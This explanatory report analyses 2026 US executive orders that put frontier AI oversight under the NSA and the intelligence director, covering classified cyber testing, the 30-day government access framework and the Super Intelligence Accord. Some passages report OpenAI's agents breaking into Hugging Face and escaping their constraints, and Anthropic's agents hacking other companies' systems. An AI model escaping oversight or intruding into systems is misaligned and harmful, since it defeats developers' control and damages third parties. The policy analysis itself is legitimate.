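# Executive orders that give national security agencies oversight of frontier AI

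## What an executive order can do, and how AI oversight reached the security agencies

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decide which AI models have cyber capabilities serious enough to call for special handling before release. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new White House task force on AI. Both steps concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The private companies that build these models had until then dealt mainly with a civilian testing centre in the Commerce Department. The president made both changes without a new law from Congress, which explains much about how they work.

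### The legal force of an executive order

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service). Presidents have nevertheless issued them since George Washington. An order has legal force only if it draws on a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president.

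The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from stopping production. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when he acts with the authorisation of Congress and weakest when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, his authority is uncertain and tends to depend on the circumstances.

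A president can tell the NSA to build a test for AI models, since the NSA works for him. But he would need a statute to forbid a company to publish a model, because that would bind a private party. Before the order, some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market because Congress gave it that power, and Congress had passed nothing comparable for AI models when Trump signed. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models. The disclaimer gave up less than it may seem to, since the order cites no statute that would have supported a licensing scheme.

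The president also cannot create a budget by executive order. Agencies must carry out Executive Order 14409 within existing law and with money Congress has already appropriated. For example, Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for information on software flaws, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it for 2027. The report also says it is unclear what resources the agencies would have for building the AI tests.

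The order also ends with a clause under which it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If the NSA misses a deadline, or applies its threshold in a way that a developer finds arbitrary, the developer cannot sue the agency for disobeying the president. But the clause does not block every lawsuit. As Richards noted, the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on how agencies must behave, lets judges review what agencies do to implement an order, though not the president's own acts, and set aside agency actions that conflict with a statute. A plaintiff must still show an injury from some agency action, which a company that handed over its model voluntarily would probably struggle to do.

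A president can revoke his own or a predecessor's executive order by issuing another, immediately and without anyone's approval. Richards gave the example of a 1992 order by President George H. W. Bush that required most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they need not join a union. Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in February 2001, and Obama revoked that in January 2009. Only Congress can break such a cycle, by writing the policy into a statute. A president could just as easily correct or end an AI oversight scheme that rests on an order alone.

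### Levers outside the order

A voluntary scheme can still be hard to refuse. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order specifies no consequences for companies that stay out, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. Ropes & Gray's client alert *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that voluntary frameworks tend to become the expected standard of care when most of an industry joins, and that firms that stay out then face informal pressure. Both law firms made these forecasts in the month the order was signed, and their clients pay them to identify risks. But the government does have statutory powers that apply to AI companies, and it has used several of them.

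The mildest tool is procurement. The government is a large customer and can attach conditions to what it buys. Bush's union notice worked this way, binding only firms that wanted federal contracts. Arnold & Porter expected that standards from the voluntary scheme might later become conditions of purchase. Courts do limit this power, and in 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an order that barred contracts with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers. The government can also exclude a supplier. In February 2026 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk. That label is meant to keep a supplier's products out of military systems.

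Export controls are quicker and blunter. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The ban covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, which presumably made it impractical to keep serving only Americans.

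The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likeliest basis. That statute lets Commerce "inform" a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known case of export control authority being used in this way on an AI model. On June 30 Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls, in a statement reproduced on Willison's blog (2026). Commerce did not need the executive order to impose these controls, which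 for eighteen days kept Anthropic from offering two of its models to the public as planned, even though the president had just ruled out mandatory licensing.

The Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, authorises the president to make companies put defence-related contracts ahead of other work, and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Its uses extend beyond military supply. President Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic, and President Biden used it to make AI developers report to the government, as described below.

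Security clearances are a less visible source of executive power. The executive branch decides who may see classified information, and the test for AI models under Executive Order 14409 is classified. Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. An engineer needs a clearance to learn how the test works, and the government can grant one quickly or slowly. A firm whose staff are cleared first will understand the test better than its rivals, even if no official intended to favour it.

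### The agencies and their missions

The NSA is part of the Defense Department and does not regulate commercial products. It collects foreign intelligence from communications and computer networks. Its director also serves as National Manager for national security systems, the government networks that handle classified, military and intelligence work. The agency therefore both looks for flaws in other countries' software and defends the government's most sensitive systems against people looking for flaws in them.

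The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian counterpart on the defensive side. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies about their network security, but it mainly offers warnings, advice and services to the hospitals, banks and utilities that make up most critical infrastructure.

Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to coordinate the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Its staff set priorities for collection and combine the agencies' findings. When President Biden divided up the government's AI work in 2024, he gave the office similar tasks, such as identifying foreign threats to American AI companies and weak points in their supply chains, but did not ask it to test models.

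The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. CAISI tests AI models under voluntary agreements with companies. NIST mostly writes guidance that firms are free to ignore, so Ropes & Gray overstated its authority in calling it a "civilian regulatory body".

None of these four bodies has a statutory power to stop a company from releasing a model. The closest thing to such a power used in 2026 was the export control directive, which came from the Commerce Department, the civilian department that houses CAISI. The choice between security and civilian agencies therefore mostly affects who tests models, who sees the results and whose judgement the president relies on, and much less who can compel companies to act.

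### From a reporting duty to the NSA

Oversight of frontier AI in the United States began on the civilian side. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 contains the order's one real obligation on private developers (Federal Register, 2023). Companies that were building, or intended to build, "dual-use foundation models", broad models that could also serve harmful ends, had to keep the Commerce Department informed about their training activities and the security around them, about who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and how they protected them, and about the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

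Biden could impose this duty because he based it on the Defense Production Act, as a paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University also noted. The duty required companies to provide information, but they did not need anyone's approval to train or release a model.

The order also contained a provisional rule for which models counted. Until Commerce replaced it, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, since a large model can be harmless and a small one can be skilled at breaking into computers. But the threshold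 was public, so a developer could work out before training whether its model would be covered. The threshold under Executive Order 14409 depends on what a model can do, which is closer to the real concern, but outsiders cannot look it up.

Section 4.8 of Biden's order called for a further document on national security, which Biden signed on October 24, 2024. That document, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is the clearest statement of how the government divided the work before 2026. It made the AI Safety Institute, the body in NIST that later became CAISI, the primary point of contact for AI developers and gave it the lead on voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release. That testing was to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act on its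 own. The Energy Department kept responsibility for nuclear risk. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer.

The NSA had a narrower role. Its AI Security Center was to develop within 120 days, in coordination with the institute, the ability to run fast, classified tests of how much a model could help with offensive cyber operations. Every agency that tested AI systems also had to share its results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. The 2024 plan therefore already included classified testing by an intelligence agency, but the results were to go to a civilian body, which also dealt with the companies. In June 2026 Trump reversed this arrangement. The NSA's director makes the decision on each model, and NIST is one of several bodies that the lead agencies consult while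 they design the process.

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the day of his inauguration. This ended the reporting duty less than fifteen months after Biden had created it. The NSA's 120-day period ended a month later, on February 21. The Congressional Research Service described a broader shift over this period from AI safety, which includes efforts to make models behave in line with human values, to AI security, which deals with attacks and attackers.

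The institute continued testing models, though in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which gave it access to major new models before and after their release. These agreements did not depend on the reporting duty, so they remained in place when it ended. However, they did not cover every frontier developer or provide for telling the public what the testers found. If nothing else had happened, voluntary testing by a civilian centre might have remained the only federal oversight for some time, as the administration was otherwise removing rules on AI.

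In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker can use, and at turning them into working attacks, called exploits. Anthropic instead gave access to a small group of critical infrastructure companies through its Project Glasswing programme. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), those companies reportedly used the model to find thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, so they could fix them before anyone published them. Executive Order 14409 names no model, but Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* described the order as a response to advances in AI models, particularly Mythos.

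The worry went beyond Anthropic. According to Arnold & Porter, only a few companies could use the most capable systems in June 2026, and they had agreed to limits on that use, but other developers would catch up and some would set no limits. If that was right, defenders had a short lead in which to find and patch the worst flaws, and the government wanted to see new models early enough to use that lead. There were already signs of attackers using AI. Davis Wright Tremaine cited a finding by Google's threat researchers that an attacker had exploited an unpublished vulnerability with a technique developed by AI, the first such case they had found. The firm also cited data from the security company CrowdStrike showing that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in a year. The Google case is stronger evidence, because CrowdStrike's figure counts all attacks by groups that use AI, whether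 or not AI made a difference.

The job went to the NSA partly because the alarm was about software flaws. Finding such flaws is a large part of the agency's work, and the 2024 memorandum had already assigned it the classified tests in that field. If Mythos's knowledge of pathogens had alarmed officials instead, the same memorandum would have pointed them to the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the civilian institute.

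## How Executive Order 14409 works, step by step

Most of Executive Order 14409 is about defending computer networks, not testing AI models. Section 2 gives agencies six cyber defence tasks, five of them due by July 2, 2026. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Only section 3, which is a few paragraphs long, deals with frontier models. Trump gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to carry out section 3.

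### Who leads and who decides

The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work under section 3. War acts through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the director of CISA. The three departments must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director, who coordinates the government's cyber policy), the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department (through NIST). The text does not mention CAISI, NIST's testing centre. NIST could involve CAISI, but the lead departments would not have to follow its advice.

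| Task | Who leads | Who is consulted | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark, section 3(a) | Treasury; War, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through CISA | Chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; science adviser; Commerce, through NIST | The three lead departments |
| Make the "determination" on covered frontier models, section 3(a) | NSA director | National Cyber Director; science adviser; CISA director; other War Department officials | NSA director |
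| Design the voluntary framework, section 3(b) | Treasury; War, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through CISA | Chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; science adviser; Commerce, through NIST | The three lead departments, working with AI developers |
| Choose trusted partners, section 3(b) | Developers and "the Federal Government" | Nobody named | Not specified |
| Form the vulnerability clearinghouse, section 2(d) | Treasury | National Cyber Director; War, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through CISA | Treasury |
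| Issue directives to civilian agencies, section 2(c) | Homeland Security, through CISA | White House budget office; national security adviser; National Cyber Director | Homeland Security, through CISA |

NIST has input into how the benchmark is built but no formal role in the determination. The Treasury has no formal role in the determination either, although the order lists it first among the lead departments. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes NIST as building the benchmark with the NSA and CISA, which gives the civilian side a larger role than the order does.

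Three days after the order, Trump issued a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. It also directs several officials, including the NSA's director, to help companies secure their data centres. The Department of War is therefore a potential customer for the models that its own agency, the NSA, evaluates.

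### A model's path through section 3

Suppose a company is training a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. During development, the company can ask the government whether the model counts as a covered frontier model, but no agency can use the order to make the company ask.

The government then applies its benchmark. The tests are secret, and the order does not specify who runs them. Either the company lets officials use an unfinished model, or officials show the tests to company staff with security clearances. The order's conditions on confidentiality and intellectual property apply only to access to covered models, and at this point nobody knows whether the model is covered. A careful company would presumably want a separate agreement before giving officials access. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the company may learn the result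 but has no right to see how close the model came to the threshold.

If the model falls below the threshold, section 3 no longer applies to it. If the model is above it, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days. During that time, the framework has to protect the company's secrets, guard against theft by insiders and limit how officials use the model. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May set the maximum at 90 days.

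Section 3 does not specify what officials should do with the model during those days. The Congressional Research Service interprets the aim as probing the model for offensive and defensive uses. The text also does not cover what happens if officials find something alarming. They cannot extend the period or order the company to fix the problem, though they could ask it to wait, which it could refuse to do.

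The company and the government also choose the trusted partners, the organisations that receive the model early. They are supposed to "collaborate" on the choice, but the order has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A power company, for instance, could use the model to find flaws in its own systems before attackers have a comparable model. Separately, section 2 has CISA help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate.

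The 30 days come before the company's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner, and the first to get access. If officials received our imaginary model on May 1 and kept it for the full period, the other partners could have it on May 31. The order doesn't specify how long the partner stage lasts or require a public release afterward, so the public might get the model in August or never.

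Many accounts leave out the partner stage. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) described government previews before models "are released to the public", and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) wrote of scrutiny "prior to public release". The Congressional Research Service states the rule correctly in its summary but later refers to "public release". These descriptions are technically true, because anything that happens before the partners get a model also happens before the public gets it. But they suggest that a model goes on general sale once the government's 30 days are over. The partner stage, which exists to give defenders time to patch their systems, is in addition to those 30 days.

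The text does not cover a company that skips the partner stage and sells to everyone at once. In that case, the 30 days would presumably run before the general release, and the press version would be right.

### What the NSA director determines

Section 3(a) directs the lead departments to build the benchmark and "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered. The next sentence begins, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". It is unclear whether the director sets the threshold, decides which models meet it, or both.

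The grammar favours the threshold, because the preceding sentence mentions nothing else to be determined. The provision on the framework supports this reading, since a developer who wants to know whether a model qualifies asks "the Federal Government", not the NSA. Tom's Hardware also read the order as having the NSA set the threshold in consultation with others.

The problem with this reading is that three departments determine the threshold in one sentence and the NSA's director determines it in the next. The two sentences are consistent if the departments set the threshold and the director decides which models meet it. Hickok (2026) takes this view in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, writing that the director makes the final decision on whether a given model crosses the threshold. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026)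 likewise describes the director as controlling the designation.

How much this matters depends on the benchmark. If it produces a single score, whoever sets the passing mark in effect decides every case in advance. But tests of hacking skill often need interpretation, because a model may find a flaw only after a hint from the tester, or break into a practice network with weaker defences than a real one. If experts have to weigh such results, the ruling on each model matters more than the threshold, and on the strict grammatical reading the order does not specify who makes that ruling. The NSA's director is the natural candidate on both readings, and most commentators have assumed that the director makes it.

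### Declining to take part, and the limits of the licensing clause

A company can, without penalty, choose not to ask about its model, withhold access after a designation, or reject the partners that officials suggest. The NSA might be able to designate a model whose developer never approached the government, since section 3(a) does not require consent and anyone can test a model once it is on sale. But the 30-day period would no longer serve its purpose by then.

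The Congressional Research Service points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the problem. It also warns that companies that join may face probing questions from officials about a model's design, training data and internal red-team results, and that attackers could target the government systems that hold the answers. A company would also have to weigh the risk of refusing, and the Service suggests that Congress consider how the June restrictions on Anthropic affect industry compliance.

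Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The NSA and CISA therefore cannot cite section 3 as grounds for making a company wait for approval. The clause does not stop an agency from using a power it gets from a statute, such as export controls, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. The National Law Review therefore overstates the clause when it calls it an explicit prohibition on such requirements.

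The clause also covers only mandatory requirements. A company could still agree by contract to hold a model back until officials had finished reviewing it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor in August that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The published text does not establish one, but the framework could come close, depending on terms the White House has not made public.

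### A test of cyber capability only

The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could guide an amateur through growing a dangerous pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. CAISI can still examine such a model under its own agreements with companies, but its findings would not make the model covered or start the 30-day process.

The order also leaves out loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot easily stop. Hacking skill is somewhat relevant, because a system that can break into computers has more ways to escape its restrictions. But a skill test measures what a system can do when asked, which is little evidence of what it might do on its own.

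The difference mattered in practice in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models. The timing of the review creates a related problem. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), officials encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible. A late review better measures what customers will get, since a model's abilities can change late in development, but by then a company may have been running the model internally for months.

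The framework may define covered models more broadly than the order does. Axios' sources said it describes them as closed-source systems with state-of-the-art capabilities and "national security risks", without clearly defining either. Those risks could include biological weapons, but *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments, and no one has reported a biological benchmark.

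### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to handle the duplicate reports and false alarms that software maintainers receive when many organisations scan the same software with models like Mythos and find the same flaws.

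The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun receiving reports. Inside Privacy (2026) dates the announcement to July 14, twelve days after the order's deadline for forming it. The Treasury manages it with CISA and the War Department. A White House official told reporters that closed models, including Mythos, would be used to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026).

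Suppose a bank's AI tool finds a flaw in a free software library that thousands of other products use. The bank reports it to Gold Eagle, which checks whether the flaw is real and whether somebody has already reported it. Gold Eagle then passes the flaw to the library's maintainers through VINCE, a platform run by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Once they have written a patch, Gold Eagle is supposed to help the people who run affected systems decide how urgently to install it. In 2021, CISA and industry had to spend months dealing with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, because few companies knew which of their products contained it.

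The reporting platform appears to be CISA's existing disclosure tool with a new source of reports, although CyberScoop described it as new and called it VINTS. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) cites CISA guidance that people with ordinary vulnerability reports should keep using VINCE. In an August 14 fact sheet quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, CISA calls Gold Eagle "a software capability", a more modest description than in the launch announcement, where Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called it the vanguard of America's cyber defence.

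Confirming and fixing flaws may be harder than sorting reports, and the security firm Luta Security notes that people still do most of that work. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard showed that developers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs, or about 6%. A clearinghouse can save maintainers from reading duplicate reports, but they still have to write the patches. Luta Security also points out that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate work only among its participants, and researchers elsewhere will keep scanning the same code.

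Companies have reasons to hesitate before sharing a list of unpatched flaws, which is valuable to an attacker and embarrassing if a regulator sees it. The Treasury had promised banks that their scan results would stay private and would not go to regulators, but American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* found that promise hard to reconcile with Gold Eagle's job of sharing findings across government. The order has no rule on what the NSA may do with a reported flaw before a patch exists, although the agency also uses software flaws to collect intelligence. Wiley Rein advised companies to check whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 would protect them from lawsuits over what they share. When the firm wrote in early September, the act was due to expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed it.

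### Binding Operational Directive 26-04

On June 10, eight days after Trump signed the order, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal civilian agencies how quickly to fix vulnerabilities. It does not bind private companies or the military. The Biometric Update article *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* called the directive the clearest enforceable measure for civilian agencies since the order.

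Agencies can't fix every flaw at once, so the directive ranks flaws by whether attackers can reach the affected system from the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, whether the attack can be automated, and how much control of the system a successful attack would give. According to Paubox, an email security company relaying a report by BleepingComputer, an agency has three days to deal with a flaw that meets all four criteria, and two weeks or two months for less serious ones. For example, the three-day deadline would apply to a flaw in the catalogue that a script can use to take over a public web server.

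In some cases an agency must also check whether anyone broke in before it installed the patch, since patching does not remove an intruder who is already inside. CISA gave AI as one reason for the new rules, because AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks on unpatched systems.

Directive 26-04 came eight days after the order, but CISA had probably been working on it already, since eight days is a short time to write a government-wide directive and CISA's notice does not mention the order. Besides faster patching, Section 2(c) told CISA to expand AI-enabled defensive tools and to help states, hospitals, banks and utilities obtain cyber tools, and the directive does neither.

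The order affects some private companies through procurement. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, announced it would make matching rules on vulnerabilities mandatory by December 7, 2026.

### What is known about implementation

On August 3 a White House official said the agencies had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official explained withholding the framework by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

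Officials went through the framework with invited companies on August 4. Forlini (2026), in *Fortune*, called the document the current draft, even though the White House had declared it complete the day before. Companies could read it but not scan or photograph it, so by September some were working from memory, according to Axios.

The public knows about the contents only from anonymous sources. During the 30 days, companies would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs of access. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, according to Axios. That is consistent with the order's long list of agencies, but companies would have no obvious point of contact.

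The framework also reportedly leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. The order makes no such exception, and its benchmark would apply to "AI models" in general. Developers cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, which is a reason to treat open models differently after release, but also to test them beforehand. If the reports are right, an open model with the hacking skills of Mythos could be released to the public without falling under the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia had staff at the meetings and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of open models, had met Trump the week before. It did not establish that Huang had influenced the exclusion.

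By August 12 the administration had not identified the models likely to be covered or set a date for the first tests, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Semafor had expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If it did, testing may have continued without a formal start. But on September 9 Axios' sources still did not know how to engage the government, who would review their models or how to define a covered one. One of them described the definition as "you know when you're making a new frontier model". That would be strange for an order built around a precise, secret threshold, though the source may have seen only the framework, not the benchmark.

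CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished, and there was no sign of a release by early December. It is also unclear whether the NSA has designated any model.

The list of participants is also uncertain. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants in the process. This is good evidence that the six companies discussed the framework with officials, but weaker evidence that any of them has handed over a model under it. Companies outside the meetings may not know enough to decide whether to join.

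News about a separate agreement makes participation harder to follow. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pledge on internal controls and outside audits. Five of the six are also on the AI Now Institute's list, which has Microsoft instead of SpaceX. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories met administration officials in early December and agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. The auditors would work for the companies, and the accord does not commit signatories to give the government early access to their models.

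## The intelligence director as AI coordinator

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's director the technical job of judging how well AI models can hack. In October 2026 Trump gave Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the wider and vaguer job of coordinating what the whole federal government does about AI. Trump announced the role on Truth Social, his social media platform. No published executive order appears to set out Clayton's powers, so outsiders have to infer them from the post, press reports about an unpublished charter, and the statute that governs his office.

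### The summer's break-ins and the White House Accord

The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July was the first of several incidents in which the company's autonomous systems escaped their constraints, according to *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar*, an AFP report in The Korea Times. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Executive Order 14409 does not cover this kind of loss of control.

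Some industry leaders and lawmakers responded by calling for a slowdown in AI development. Clayton told CNBC in September that AI was a "national security issue" and argued against a pause because other countries would carry on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who coordinated the administration's AI policy until March, was more sympathetic to a slowdown but left it to the companies, telling them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

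The White House Accord on Super Intelligence follows the same approach. On September 29 Trump hosted a lunch for nearly two dozen technology executives, and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the one-page document. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

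The signatories promised four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

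Stock market rules for company accounts similarly combine internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces those rules, from 2017 to 2020. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, he has also cited as a precedent the way financial regulators worked out risk models with the industry. But a statute requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, and a federal board inspects the audit firms. The Accord has no such backing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Accountants also have detailed rules for preparing accounts, while the signatories have only agreed to meet regularly and write standards.

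Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that it could still have legal effects, because regulators or private parties could sue a signatory for deceptive practices if it broke its public promise, and the SEC could act against a listed company whose promise had misled investors. This is possible in principle, but a regulator would have to show that a company had failed to put "robust internal controls" in place, and the Accord does not define "robust". The signatories accepted that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

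### Executive Order 14434 and the word "Super Intelligence"

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on the same day as the Accord, but the order does not mention it. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They do not have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants. The order places no duties on private companies and has no penalties.

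The order defines "Super Intelligence" as everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, including a bank's fraud filter. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any person.

The order's request for draft legislation could matter later. Within 60 days, by November 28, the president's science adviser had to send Trump a proposed federal definition of the new term, reflecting the capabilities that the order's opening section attributes to "today's frontier systems". The adviser does not have to publish his draft. Only Congress can put a new definition into law, and Arnold & Porter note that it could be broader or narrower than the present one. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*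 lists laws that might need adapting, including the provisions authorising NIST's work on AI standards. If Congress limited the term to the most capable systems, for example, that work might no longer cover ordinary commercial software.

On November 28 Trump wrote that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, would soon make the term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. Executive Order 14434 would not support such a rule for companies, because it covers only the executive branch's own documents. It also creates no task force and gives Clayton no role.

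### The legal footing of the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, five days after the order. He wrote that it would coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and would handle the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. El Cronista noted that the post set no timeline and gave no indication of the group's authority.

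The details come from a charter obtained by *The Wall Street Journal* and then *Politico*. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of *Politico*'s article, reports that three people familiar with the discussions confirmed it was genuine. According to the conservative site RedState (2026), the Force first met in the week of October 12 and reportedly adopted the charter at that meeting. The Force thus seems to be based on a presidential announcement and an internal document.

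Trump had said in September that he would model his AI force on the Space Force, but the two have little in common legally. Congress established the Space Force by statute in 2019 as a branch of the military, with its own personnel and budget. A president can have his officials meet and write a report without a statute, but a group formed this way has only the powers its members already hold. The AI force itself cannot issue subpoenas, fine a company or delay a model's release. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still bring a case under the commission's own statute, and the Pentagon can still choose its suppliers.

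An executive order would not have added to these powers, but it would have put the mandate in the *Federal Register*, where Congress and the companies could read it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations.

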